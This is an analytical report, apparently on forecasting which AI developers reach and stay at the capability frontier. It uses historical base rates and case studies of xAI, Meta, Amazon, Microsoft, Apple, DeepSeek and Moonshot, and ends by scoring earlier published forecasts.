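None of the four histories has a close equivalent of distillation, in which a rival trains its model directly on the text that another model produces. Flying on a Boeing doesn't help an airline's engineers build one. The nearest comparison is foreign help with nuclear weapons, which Yusuf found to be a major factor in their spread. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan sold Libya both centrifuges and weapon designs, but Libya still didn't come close to building a bomb. A capable buyer gains much more from such help than an incapable one, and the same is probably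 true of distillation.

The cases also differ in what counts as success. A country that copies the bomb of 1945 becomes a nuclear power, and that fixed target gets easier to reach every year, as does matching GPT-4. The six-month test moves with the leaders, as the leading edge in chips does. Airliners need a regulator's approval before anyone can buy them, which Mitsubishi failed to get, while most AI developers can release a model when they choose. The nuclear record therefore suits questions about intention and the chip record questions about keeping up, but neither covers the whole forecast.

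### Ranges a forecaster may borrow

These ranges are judgments based on a few dozen cases. A forecaster can start from them before looking at evidence about a particular organization.

| Question | Historical figures | Starting range for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Will an organization with the means make a serious attempt? | 16 or 17 of about 40 countries with the know-how, just over half of those that explored it, a minority of radio makers | 30% to 55% |
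| Will a serious attempt eventually succeed? | 3 of 9 decided nuclear projects since 1970, about 60% of all of them, one or two of four airliners | 30% to 60% |
| Will an organization with the means eventually succeed? | about a quarter of countries with nuclear know-how | 10% to 33% |
| Will a current frontier developer still qualify a year later? | 92% a year in chips, or 76% to 80% per generation | 75% to 90% |
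| How long will a successful first attempt take? | 1.6 to 1.8 times the planned time for the two late airliners | 1.5 to 2 times the plan |

The third row is the product of the first two. If 20 organizations have the means, it implies that two to seven will eventually succeed. An organization belongs in the second row if it has rented a large cluster, hired people who have led big training runs and promised to release a general-purpose model, because it has already made a serious attempt.

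"Eventually" covers decades in some of these records, so the probability of success by a fixed date has to be lower. The last row helps estimate how much lower. If a lab plans to release a frontier model in 12 months, a forecaster should expect it to take 18 to 24 even if the lab succeeds, and should assign well under half of the lab's total chance of success to the first year. The ability to rent compute and copy methods is a reason to use the upper half of the ranges for success, at least for a lab with an experienced team.

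Eight developers passed the six-month test between January and August 2026. If 75% to 90% stay at the frontier each year, about five or six of them would still pass two years later, before counting newcomers. The 75% figure treats each year as a full generation, which seems closer to the pace of AI than the two or three years typical in chips. The odds are much worse if losses depend on rising costs instead of time. Five out of six chipmakers dropped out as the cost of a factory rose tenfold, and AI's entry cost could rise tenfold in two to three years. AI has not had losses that severe so far, probably because renting and copying are much easier than in chipmaking.

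The size of Kennedy's error shouldn't be used to adjust AI forecasts. Dividing any list of possible entrants by four to eight would treat a famous warning as a typical forecast, and AI forecasters have also predicted too few entrants, as Belfield did in ruling out start-ups.

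## Organizations that had the means and fell short or came late

AI companies that already had the resources offer a more direct test than chips or airliners. A forecaster can use the four prerequisites as a screen that lists every organization above set levels of compute, capital, talent and data. A false positive is an organization that the screen lists but that doesn't reach the frontier. xAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple all had far more money than Moonshot did when it passed the six-month test, and each has looked like a failure at some point. The reason for the failure affects the next forecast, because a company that executed badly can fix the problem and try again, while one that earns more by renting out its chips may never make a serious attempt.

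### xAI built fast and then rented out its chips

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. In 2024 the company turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it says took 122 days. It doubled the cluster in about three more months. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* calls this record time and reports that the rocket engineers who now run the data centers work very differently.

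xAI soon got results from its chips. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored about 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points below GPT-5. If the record rose 14 points a year, it would have been about 142 at the start of January 2025, so Grok 4 passed the six-month test by about five points. It also led the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. Anyone scoring the screen that summer would have counted xAI as a success, and a late start can't explain what went wrong afterwards.

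xAI lost many of its key people over the following months. By March 2026 nine co-founders had left, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*. Fortune (2026) reported that about a dozen senior engineers had gone too, and that xAI had paused Macrohard, its project for an agent that could do any office job, after the project's new leader quit within weeks. Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganization. Insiders blamed burnout and Musk's management style, according to The Next Web. The talent checklist's question about whether the people behind the latest model are still there would have picked this up by March.

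Coding was xAI's clearest weakness. Musk admitted at a conference that "Grok is currently behind in coding", and in April Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were using Claude instead. Also in April, SpaceX, which had bought xAI for $250 billion in stock in February, said it might buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. In *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Peers took this as a sign that xAI couldn't catch up on its own.

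Some of the hardware was also hard to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had delays sending data when it tried to link Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had aging network equipment and several generations of Nvidia chips. Mixed chips are hard to use efficiently because, in an ordinary training run, every chip has to finish its share of a batch before the parameters change. If a GB200 works 2.53 times as fast as an H100 and both get equal shares, the GB200 sits idle for 60% of each step. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but that makes the software more complicated.

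Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes too far in claiming that SpaceX couldn't use the site to train Grok, because xAI had trained Grok 4 there. The difficulty was connecting it to newer sites for a larger training run. Light in a fiber covers the ten miles between them in under a tenth of a millisecond, and Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, so the distance isn't a physical barrier. This looks more like an engineering shortfall than a limit that any owner of those chips would have hit.

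The site was still useful for inference, which doesn't need all the chips to work in sync. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 chips across the Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month, according to Fortune (2026). Google's deal followed weeks later at more than twice the price per chip, probably because Anthropic took many of the older chips. Together the contracts were worth about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

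Anthropic then enlarged its agreements several times. 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), citing Anthropic's share prospectus, reports that the company will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) gives Google's payments as $920 million a month, from a SpaceX filing, while reports in November put them at about $800 million. On either figure, the two companies together will pay SpaceX roughly $4 billion a month, about twice what Anthropic was spending on R&D compute in the third quarter.

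SpaceX kept training its own models. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2. In August SpaceXAI (called xAI until July) released Grok 4.6, made partly by training the previous model for longer on AI-generated data. The company reported a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). That score put Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5, which had come out nine weeks earlier. Epoch's index shows a longer lag of just over six months.

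Musk seems to have thought that Grok was behind its competitors. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, summarizes a November report in the New York Times that Musk had expressed concern inside the company that its AI work was falling behind. Musk also briefly renamed an internal group chat to refer to selling compute, because the company's own products weren't competitive enough. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok wasn't the leader in its market and desperately needed to catch up. These accounts are secondhand but consistent. They also compare Grok with the market leader, and a company can be well short of first place and still be within six months of the leader.

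Poor execution is a better explanation for how xAI lost its position than Musk keeping chips from Grok because renting them out earned more. The departures and the weak coding came before the first rental contract, and The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* describes Musk as reluctant to rent at first. There was also no obvious shortage of chips. On the mid-2026 count, SpaceXAI would still have about 770,000 H100e after the Google and Reflection contracts, enough for five clusters of the size needed for Grok 4, although Anthropic's later contracts may have taken some of them.

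Rental income may now be making the company less willing to compete. Kitson reports that Musk has pressed technical staff to focus more on revenue per chip than on benchmarks, and that in September the company ended its AI tutoring program and disbanded the team behind Grok's image tools. Some staff on other projects moved to Grok's core functions, so the cuts were partly meant to concentrate work on the main model. In the third quarter SpaceX's AI unit took in $7.56 billion, more than its space and communications businesses combined, and Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of the group's revenue.

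SpaceX could still give Grok more compute, though Wccftech asks whether it is slowly abandoning the model. The contracts' fixed terms end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel, and Musk has said SpaceX would happily take the compute back. It may be able to, because Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is handing back chips and that SpaceX is cutting its rents. SpaceX is also still buying chips, and analysts at the bank Nomura think it has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026, 凤凰网 reports. Losing a tenant would free chips for Grok but also remove much of the money for new ones, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as clearly good or bad news for the next model.

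### Meta failed in 2025 and recovered in 2026

At the start of 2025 Meta looked strong on every prerequisite. It was one of the largest owners of AI chips, it had a very profitable advertising business and billions of users, and its Llama 3.1 had come close to the best closed models the summer before. But Llama 4, released that April, was a disappointment. Meta advertised second place on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, but had submitted a special version tuned for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, below the 73.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview almost seven months earlier. Llama 4 therefore very probably failed the six-month test.

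Meta hadn't run out of compute. It was also training a far larger model, Behemoth, which used 288 billion parameters for each token. Meta described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. One pass through that much text would take

$$6 \times (288 \times 10^9) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is more than twice GPT-4's total and about four fifths of GPT-5's. Meta gave a figure of 32,000 chips for the run, each sustaining 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one pass takes about seven weeks. Meta postponed the release and eventually moved on to a new line of models. A definition of the frontier based on compute would have come close to counting Behemoth as an arrival.

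Mark Zuckerberg responded by buying talent. In June 2025 Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang, who became head of a new division called Superintelligence Labs (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The investment exceeded OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for the whole year. Zuckerberg also recruited researchers personally, with hand-delivered soup, enormous pay packages and a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the older parts of its AI organization.

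The promise of compute mattered because Meta's recommendation systems were using about half of its chips. According to Epoch, Meta turned sharply toward frontier AI late that year and also signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Muse Spark came out in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. On the September version of Epoch's data, its lag was nearly five months, short enough to pass. Muse Wonder followed on October 12. Meta trained it at Prometheus, a data center of about a gigawatt, and Zuckerberg called it "a much larger and more advanced class of models". In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) quoted Wang's description of "true frontier models" and cautioned that Meta's results still had to hold up in independent testing.

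Meta mostly caught up in capability, since Lambert ranked its new models near the top within a week. But Lambert asked whether Meta belonged in the first tier with OpenAI and Anthropic or in a second tier with Google and xAI. Artificial Analysis listed Wonder among the most expensive models, so Meta wasn't offering particularly good value.

Poor execution is again the best explanation for the failure. Meta hadn't started late, it was willing to spend, and it had enough chips for a run as large as Behemoth's even while its recommendation systems used half the fleet. It's harder to say what fixed the problem, because Meta changed its people, its organization and its allocation of chips within about six months. Since it had already used a lot of compute on Behemoth without success, new people and management probably did more to produce Spark than the new chip allocation did. But Meta could hardly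 have trained Wonder, a much larger model, without a site like Prometheus.

Meta funded its second attempt to reach the AI frontier with advertising revenue, and its AI-related investments could total $145 billion in 2026. After a company releases a bad model, a forecaster should therefore lower their estimate of its chances less if its other businesses can pay for the next one.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Apple mostly bought from others

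Amazon and Microsoft each own millions of H100 equivalents and have tried to build general-purpose models, but neither was among the top five labs in Artificial Analysis's September 2026 ranking. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of these efforts and thinks they may now have a lot of compute, so any explanation of why the two companies fell short is provisional.

Amazon set up a lab for advanced AI in 2024 after hiring much of the team from Adept, a start-up that built AI agents. It released its first Nova models that December and a larger one, Nova Premier, in April 2025. Amazon marketed the family largely on speed and price, and suggested distilling smaller models from Premier. A second generation followed in December 2025. The models were respectable, but none came close to the record.

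Amazon's chips train frontier models, but those models belong to its customers. By the end of 2024, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was building data centers for it. By the end of 2025, the Indiana campus alone had three times the compute needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's. OpenAI signed up as a customer in February 2026. In April, Amazon and Anthropic agreed on an expansion that aimed to bring a gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online within the year.

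Rental prices give a rough estimate of the income a company forgoes when it trains a model on its own chips. A cluster big enough to train Grok 4 holds about 57,000 Blackwell chips, which would rent for $1.7 billion a year at the usual long-contract price and $5.7 billion at the price Google pays SpaceX. Amazon can afford to lose that much, but it would be trading secure income for a chance to compete with two of its largest customers. Amazon's results have been modest, most plausibly because it had a better use for the chips, although mediocre execution could have produced the same outcome. When a company tries at a moderate scale, outsiders have difficulty telling these explanations apart.

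Microsoft had less reason to build its own models because it already had rights to OpenAI's. Its contract with OpenAI also restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. In August 2025, Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, which it trained on about 15,000 H100s, roughly a tenth the size of a cluster used for Grok 4. The model entered LMArena's ranking in 13th place. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman.

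Microsoft's record up to then mostly reflects a lack of will, which was written into a contract. After that date, its late start is the better explanation. Meta, which had an established lab to build on, took ten months after reorganizing to produce a qualifying model and sixteen to produce one near the top. Suleyman's team had been at work for about ten months when Artificial Analysis published its September ranking, so the team's absence from the top five is weak evidence of whether it will succeed. Microsoft also has no chips to spare. The Information reports that the company held talks over the summer about leasing capacity from SpaceX.

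Apple had enough money to compete at the AI frontier but never bought the chips to do so. In its 2025 financial year it earned about $112 billion and spent roughly $13 billion on capital investment of every kind, compared with Meta's $72 billion or so in 2025. Apple trained the larger of its 2024 models on 8,192 rented Google TPUs, which together are about as fast as 2,300 H100s in the number format usually used for training. In March 2025 it delayed an improved version of its assistant Siri. That July the head of its foundation models team, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta during Zuckerberg's hiring campaign. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini.

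Apple executed poorly, as the Siri delay showed, but it had never spent enough to reach the frontier even with good execution. Buying a model from Google makes commercial sense for Apple, which sells phones and computers and can switch suppliers if another model gets better. The deal reportedly cost about $1 billion a year, less than half the low estimate of what it cost to stay within six months of the leaders in late 2026. Apple would have ranked near the top of a screen based on money alone, but a minimum compute requirement would have excluded it.

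### The date of scoring changes the result

The table scores the five companies on their releases from January to August of 2025 and of 2026. The 2025 verdicts, except Grok 4's, are inferences from rankings, benchmark results and the scale of each effort.

| Company | January to August 2025 | January to August 2026 | Best explanation for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, later SpaceXAI | passed with Grok 4 | passed, though Grok 4.6 narrowly missed | poor execution after an early success |
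| Meta | failed with Llama 4 | passed with Muse Spark | poor execution, since repaired |
| Amazon | failed with Nova Premier | no sign of a pass | a better use for the chips |
| Microsoft | failed with MAI-1-preview | no sign of a pass | lack of will, then a late start |
| Apple | no serious attempt | buys from Google | lack of will |

Meta counts as a false positive in the middle column and a success in the next, although a forecaster would have listed it for the same reasons both times. SpaceXAI counts as a success in both, though its owner was reportedly worried about its products by November 2026. If the standard had been a top-three place, Meta would have passed in September 2026 and SpaceXAI, then fourth, would have failed.

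A screen for companies that owned or could use at least 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025 would list nine, excluding ByteDance, whose total is a guess. Five of them (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) had passed the six-month test by August 2026. The other four (Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave) are false positives. That is a good result for such a crude rule, but only four would have passed if Meta's recovery had taken another year.

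The result also makes compute look more predictive than it is, because some of the chips came after the success. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for so much compute in 2025 because they already had leading models and the customers those models brought in. Meta and xAI are a fairer test, since they bought very large numbers of chips before they had a competitive model or while they were losing ground. Both reached the frontier at some point but had trouble staying there.

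Considering whether a company intends to compete at the frontier removes most of the false positives. Oracle and CoreWeave rent out chips and don't train general-purpose models to compete with their customers, and excluding them raises the score to five out of seven. Excluding Amazon and Microsoft as well, because they relied on partners, would make the score perfect, but only by fitting the rule to the known answer. The rule might also then miss Microsoft's arrival if Suleyman's team succeeds. A forecaster can keep such companies on the list at a reduced probability and raise it after an observable change, such as the end of a contractual restriction, a new team with its own large cluster, or a promised release date.

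## Entrants that a screen on compute underrated

A screen can also miss organizations that do reach the frontier. The cutoff of 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025 caught five of the eight developers that passed the six-month test between January and August 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai were among the three it missed, and each probably had only tens of thousands of H100e. A similar cutoff a year earlier would have missed DeepSeek. A lower cutoff would have caught these developers, but only if outsiders could have known about their chips in time.

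### What outsiders could see of DeepSeek in 2023

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese trading fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reports that the fund set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 chips. Two years later it spent a billion yuan, or about $150 million, on another with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The United States didn't restrict A100 sales to China until August 2022. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), one of Liang's business partners said "we didn't take him seriously" when he talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster.

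Ten thousand A100s running at 40% of peak for 100 days perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, half of what GPT-4's training took. GPT-4 was the largest known training run when High-Flyer named its new company DeepSeek in May 2023, so a cluster of that size could have reached a tenth of GPT-4's compute in about three weeks. Yu's article cited a count by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven, which found that at most five companies in China, including High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 such chips.

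The other prerequisites looked mixed. High-Flyer had managed over 100 billion yuan in 2021 and could pay for research with its own money, which mattered because Liang found venture capitalists reluctant to fund research without a quick product. He also said plainly that DeepSeek would build general-purpose models and leave applications to others. The team was the weak point, because most of its core technical staff had graduated within the previous two years and nobody was known to have led a large training run.

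A careful forecaster reading this in 2023 would have listed DeepSeek, because it had the chips and had already begun a serious attempt. Such attempts had historically succeeded 30% to 60% of the time, and DeepSeek's team was untested, so a sensible estimate of its chance of ever reaching the frontier would have been about 30%, and lower for reaching it by January 2025. DeepSeek's arrival surprised most observers, but a forecaster using this method would have considered it a realistic possibility.

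Spotting DeepSeek early was harder than it looks now, because a forecaster at the time didn't know which Chinese-language interview to read. But more evidence kept appearing. In July 2024 Yu described DeepSeek's backer as the only company outside the technology giants with 10,000 A100s in reserve. That November, two months before R1's full release, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

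A badly designed screen, with a cutoff that rose in step with the largest clusters, would still have included DeepSeek in 2023 but dropped it in 2024, just before it succeeded. By 2024 the leaders were building clusters of 100,000 H100s, and High-Flyer's A100s were equivalent to about 3,000 of those. The A100s gave DeepSeek an early start and experience of running a large cluster, but it trained V3 on H800s, newer chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls.

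### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that training it took 2.788 million H800-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The company's report said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the later work on R1. If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the R&D compute for V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million.

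Many readers nevertheless compared $5.6 million with American companies' whole budgets. Zvi likened this to comparing what one company spends on apples with what another spends on food. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4's final run, which cost about $80 million at rental prices. If the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, then 21 months after GPT-4's release a model as good should have cost

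$$\frac{\$80\ \text{million}}{3.9^{\,21/12}} \approx \$7\ \text{million}$$

DeepSeek beat the trend of falling training costs, because V3 was better than GPT-4, but ordinary progress explains most of what it seemed to save. A forecaster who knew the trend would have expected some capable team to train a GPT-4-class model for several million dollars by the time V3 came out.

R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, followed on January 20, 2025. It came about a month after the first model to reach the same score on the Epoch index, so it passed the six-month test. Zvi later estimated, however, that DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind overall, though it had copied some key abilities faster. He blamed the panic partly on a free app that showed the model's reasoning and on a release date just before several American launches.

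R1 also arrived while reinforcement learning was still cheap, as no company had yet spent heavily on that stage of training. Only four months earlier, in September 2024, OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked. Forecasters couldn't have predicted o1 from chip counts, but once it was released they should have raised the chances of every capable follower, because a big stock of chips would matter less than usual for a few months.

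### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

The advantage didn't last. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4, whose larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives 33 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which implies

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^9) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

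DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with less than half of GPT-4's total compute and about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. It reported that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and concluded that the model trailed the best models by about three to six months.

The US government's testers got a worse result. CAISI (2026) found that V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which it had chosen before seeing any results. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, is unpublished. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. The version CAISI used is also unpublished, though a few outside parties may have seen it.

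| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math, public) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding, public) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (coding, unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, unpublished) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on the public coding test and 41% on the unpublished one, PortBench. V4 has almost the same profile, so its drop doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek tuned it to the public tests. Some of the drop probably comes from PortBench being harder, which separates strong models from merely good ones. Whatever the cause, a developer that chooses its own benchmarks can make its lag look several months shorter. V4 Pro failed the six-month test on both CAISI's measure and Epoch's.

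DeepSeek's results since then call for the same caution. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports that this smaller model scored 74.2% on a software engineering test, just above Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis had scored its previous version at 50 in the summer, seven points below Kimi K3, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

### Moonshot's borrowed chips

Moonshot was harder to spot because most of its compute belonged to someone else. After K3's release in July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained it on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several sources said the chips were H200s. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied that they were H200s but did not deny supplying the cluster.

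An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory. Running at 40% of that speed, 20,000 H200s perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is more than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. K3 may have needed much less. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Zvi's figures suggest it uses only about 50 billion for each token. If Moonshot pretrained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4, the cluster could have finished pretraining in two weeks, leaving plenty of time for experiments and reinforcement learning.

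Moonshot's finances would have ranked it low on most lists. Its latest round raised $2 billion, less than a year's spending at the low estimate of entry cost in late 2026. NDTV reported that its revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June. Moonshot had enough compute to build a strong model, K3, but less than two days after the launch, demand had pushed its computing infrastructure close to capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers.

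Two public facts would have helped a forecaster. The first was Alibaba's investment in Moonshot. The Next Web reports that Alibaba expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, so an investor's available chips should count toward a start-up's potential compute, though at less than full weight. The second was Moonshot's record. In November 2025 CAISI tested its K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Moonshot had already passed the six-month test once by July 2026, so K3 shouldn't have surprised forecasters who followed its record. The main error was underrating Moonshot earlier, before it had a competitive model.

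Lowering the cutoff to 20,000 H100e would have caught Moonshot, but organizations outside the five American leaders had 6 to 10 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for 300 to 500 clusters of that size. At this level, compute is useless as a screen unless it is combined with evidence that a company has a good team and is trying to build a general-purpose model. For example, Alibaba owned or controlled the cluster, yet some of its own staff were disappointed that Moonshot had produced the better model with similar resources.

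#### Disputed and canceled chip deals

The 20,000 chips weren't Moonshot's only source of compute. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) covers the US government's claim that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that Moonshot could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but didn't say whether it rented them, which is generally legal, or bought them, which would break American rules.

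Some of the most striking stories add little to a compute estimate, including one about a deal that came to light in November. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers for 32 servers at a price of $64.8 million, roughly 350% above the American rate. The owner, a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no relationship with the owner. Even if the documents are accurate, 32 servers normally hold only 256 chips, about 1% as many as the Alibaba cluster.

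Moonshot's cancellation of a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia may matter more. It dropped the deal after the United States announced a rule against remote access by Chinese companies, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the usual price on a long contract, $150 million would rent about 5,000 chips for a year, or 12,600 H100e. Moonshot's next model, K4, is meant to be significantly larger than K3, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. K4 is therefore less likely to arrive on time unless Moonshot finds a replacement for the deal.

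### Kimi K3 on tests that Moonshot didn't choose

Moonshot itself acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models above it on the Artificial Analysis index. On the 35 benchmarks that the company published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable on 12, as counted by scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Twenty-four of those 35 tested vision or the use of software tools, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. The Artificial Analysis index is similarly skewed, with agent tasks and short coding problems making up 58% of its weight. scaling01 considers it a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. It was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set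 of very hard mathematics problems.

K3 did worse in hacking tests run jointly by Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI. In one test, models had to turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

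K3's weak hacking results don't prove that its other scores were inflated. Fable refuses many hacking requests, so a developer that learned partly from its outputs would have gotten little help with hacking. The testers also had limited access to K3 and called their results preliminary. The evidence supports a pass on the six-month test for general capability and a fail if the frontier means hacking or research mathematics, but it doesn't support the claim that China had caught up.

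### How published forecasts did

In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether three very good Indian engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both things. After DeepSeek released R1, many people quoted the first half of his answer as a failed prediction that nobody could challenge OpenAI.

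Altman was asked about a team with $10 million, and DeepSeek is a poor counterexample to his answer. V3's final training run would have fit within that budget, but High-Flyer had spent about $150 million on one cluster before DeepSeek existed. Mirendil's coding model comes closer because its compute cost less than $10 million, but it was specialized and the company had raised $200 million. No team is known to have passed the six-month test on a total budget of $10 million, so Altman's remark still holds for the case he was asked about, though it fails as a general claim about start-ups.

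In a 2025 article, Sequoia Capital named five "finalists" in the AI race as it had looked a year earlier: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At that time, all five had models as good as GPT-4 and the money to keep scaling. Sequoia is often remembered for this list, but the same article revised it by naming new players such as DeepSeek.

All five developers on the 2024 list passed the six-month test in 2026, but so did three developers that were not on it. With a three-month cutoff for June to August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, and both were on the list.

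*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, a LessWrong post, made a more precise forecast. It listed the same five developers as the only contenders for "2026 frontier AI training compute", apart from a tiny chance that Huawei would solve its supply problems and equip a Chinese company. The post defined that compute as about 400,000 Blackwell chips, a one-gigawatt system costing $35 billion to $45 billion. It described only OpenAI and Google as certain to have that much and the other three as plausible.

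By that definition, the forecast has held up. Each of the five had roughly a million H100e by mid-2026, the equivalent of 400,000 Blackwell chips, while the cluster reported for K3 was a fiftieth of that size. The post's doubts about Anthropic, Meta and xAI were, if anything, too strong. The forecast was wrong only if read as a claim that nobody else would build a competitive model.

The post argued that reasoning models run much faster on systems that link many chips so tightly that they work almost as one. H100s come in groups of eight, while the newer racks link 72. One reader concluded that a company without the larger systems had "no chance at the frontier". That conclusion was too strong if K3 was trained on H200s, which also come in groups of eight, although Moonshot may have used Blackwell chips as well.

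*The Warring States Period*, a July 2026 essay, counts ten labs operating at scale, including four Chinese ones and Mistral. Its author admits having underestimated the money available to challengers, but argues that the barriers to entry haven't fallen, because most of the challengers have rich parent companies or access to large pools of capital. The author's 2025 prediction that the returns would go mainly to a few companies looks sound so far, since Anthropic's revenue was about 200 times Moonshot's in mid-2026.

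| Forecast | On the six-month test | On a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: a small team with $10 million can't compete | holds | holds |
| The five finalists of 2024 | all five passed, but three others did too | holds for a three-month cutoff |
| LessWrong, June 2025: no contenders beyond five | fails if read as a claim about capability | holds for gigawatt-scale compute |
| *The Warring States Period*'s view in 2025: returns go to a few companies | missed the money that reached challengers | holds for revenue |

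Liang, too, made a forecast in the May 2023 interview. He said that no company could quickly build a crushing technical advantage, and that both large companies and start-ups would have their own language models by 2024 at the latest. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right about followers. Most of the published forecasts underrated followers because they were based on what it would take to lead, and DeepSeek and Moonshot only needed to follow closely.

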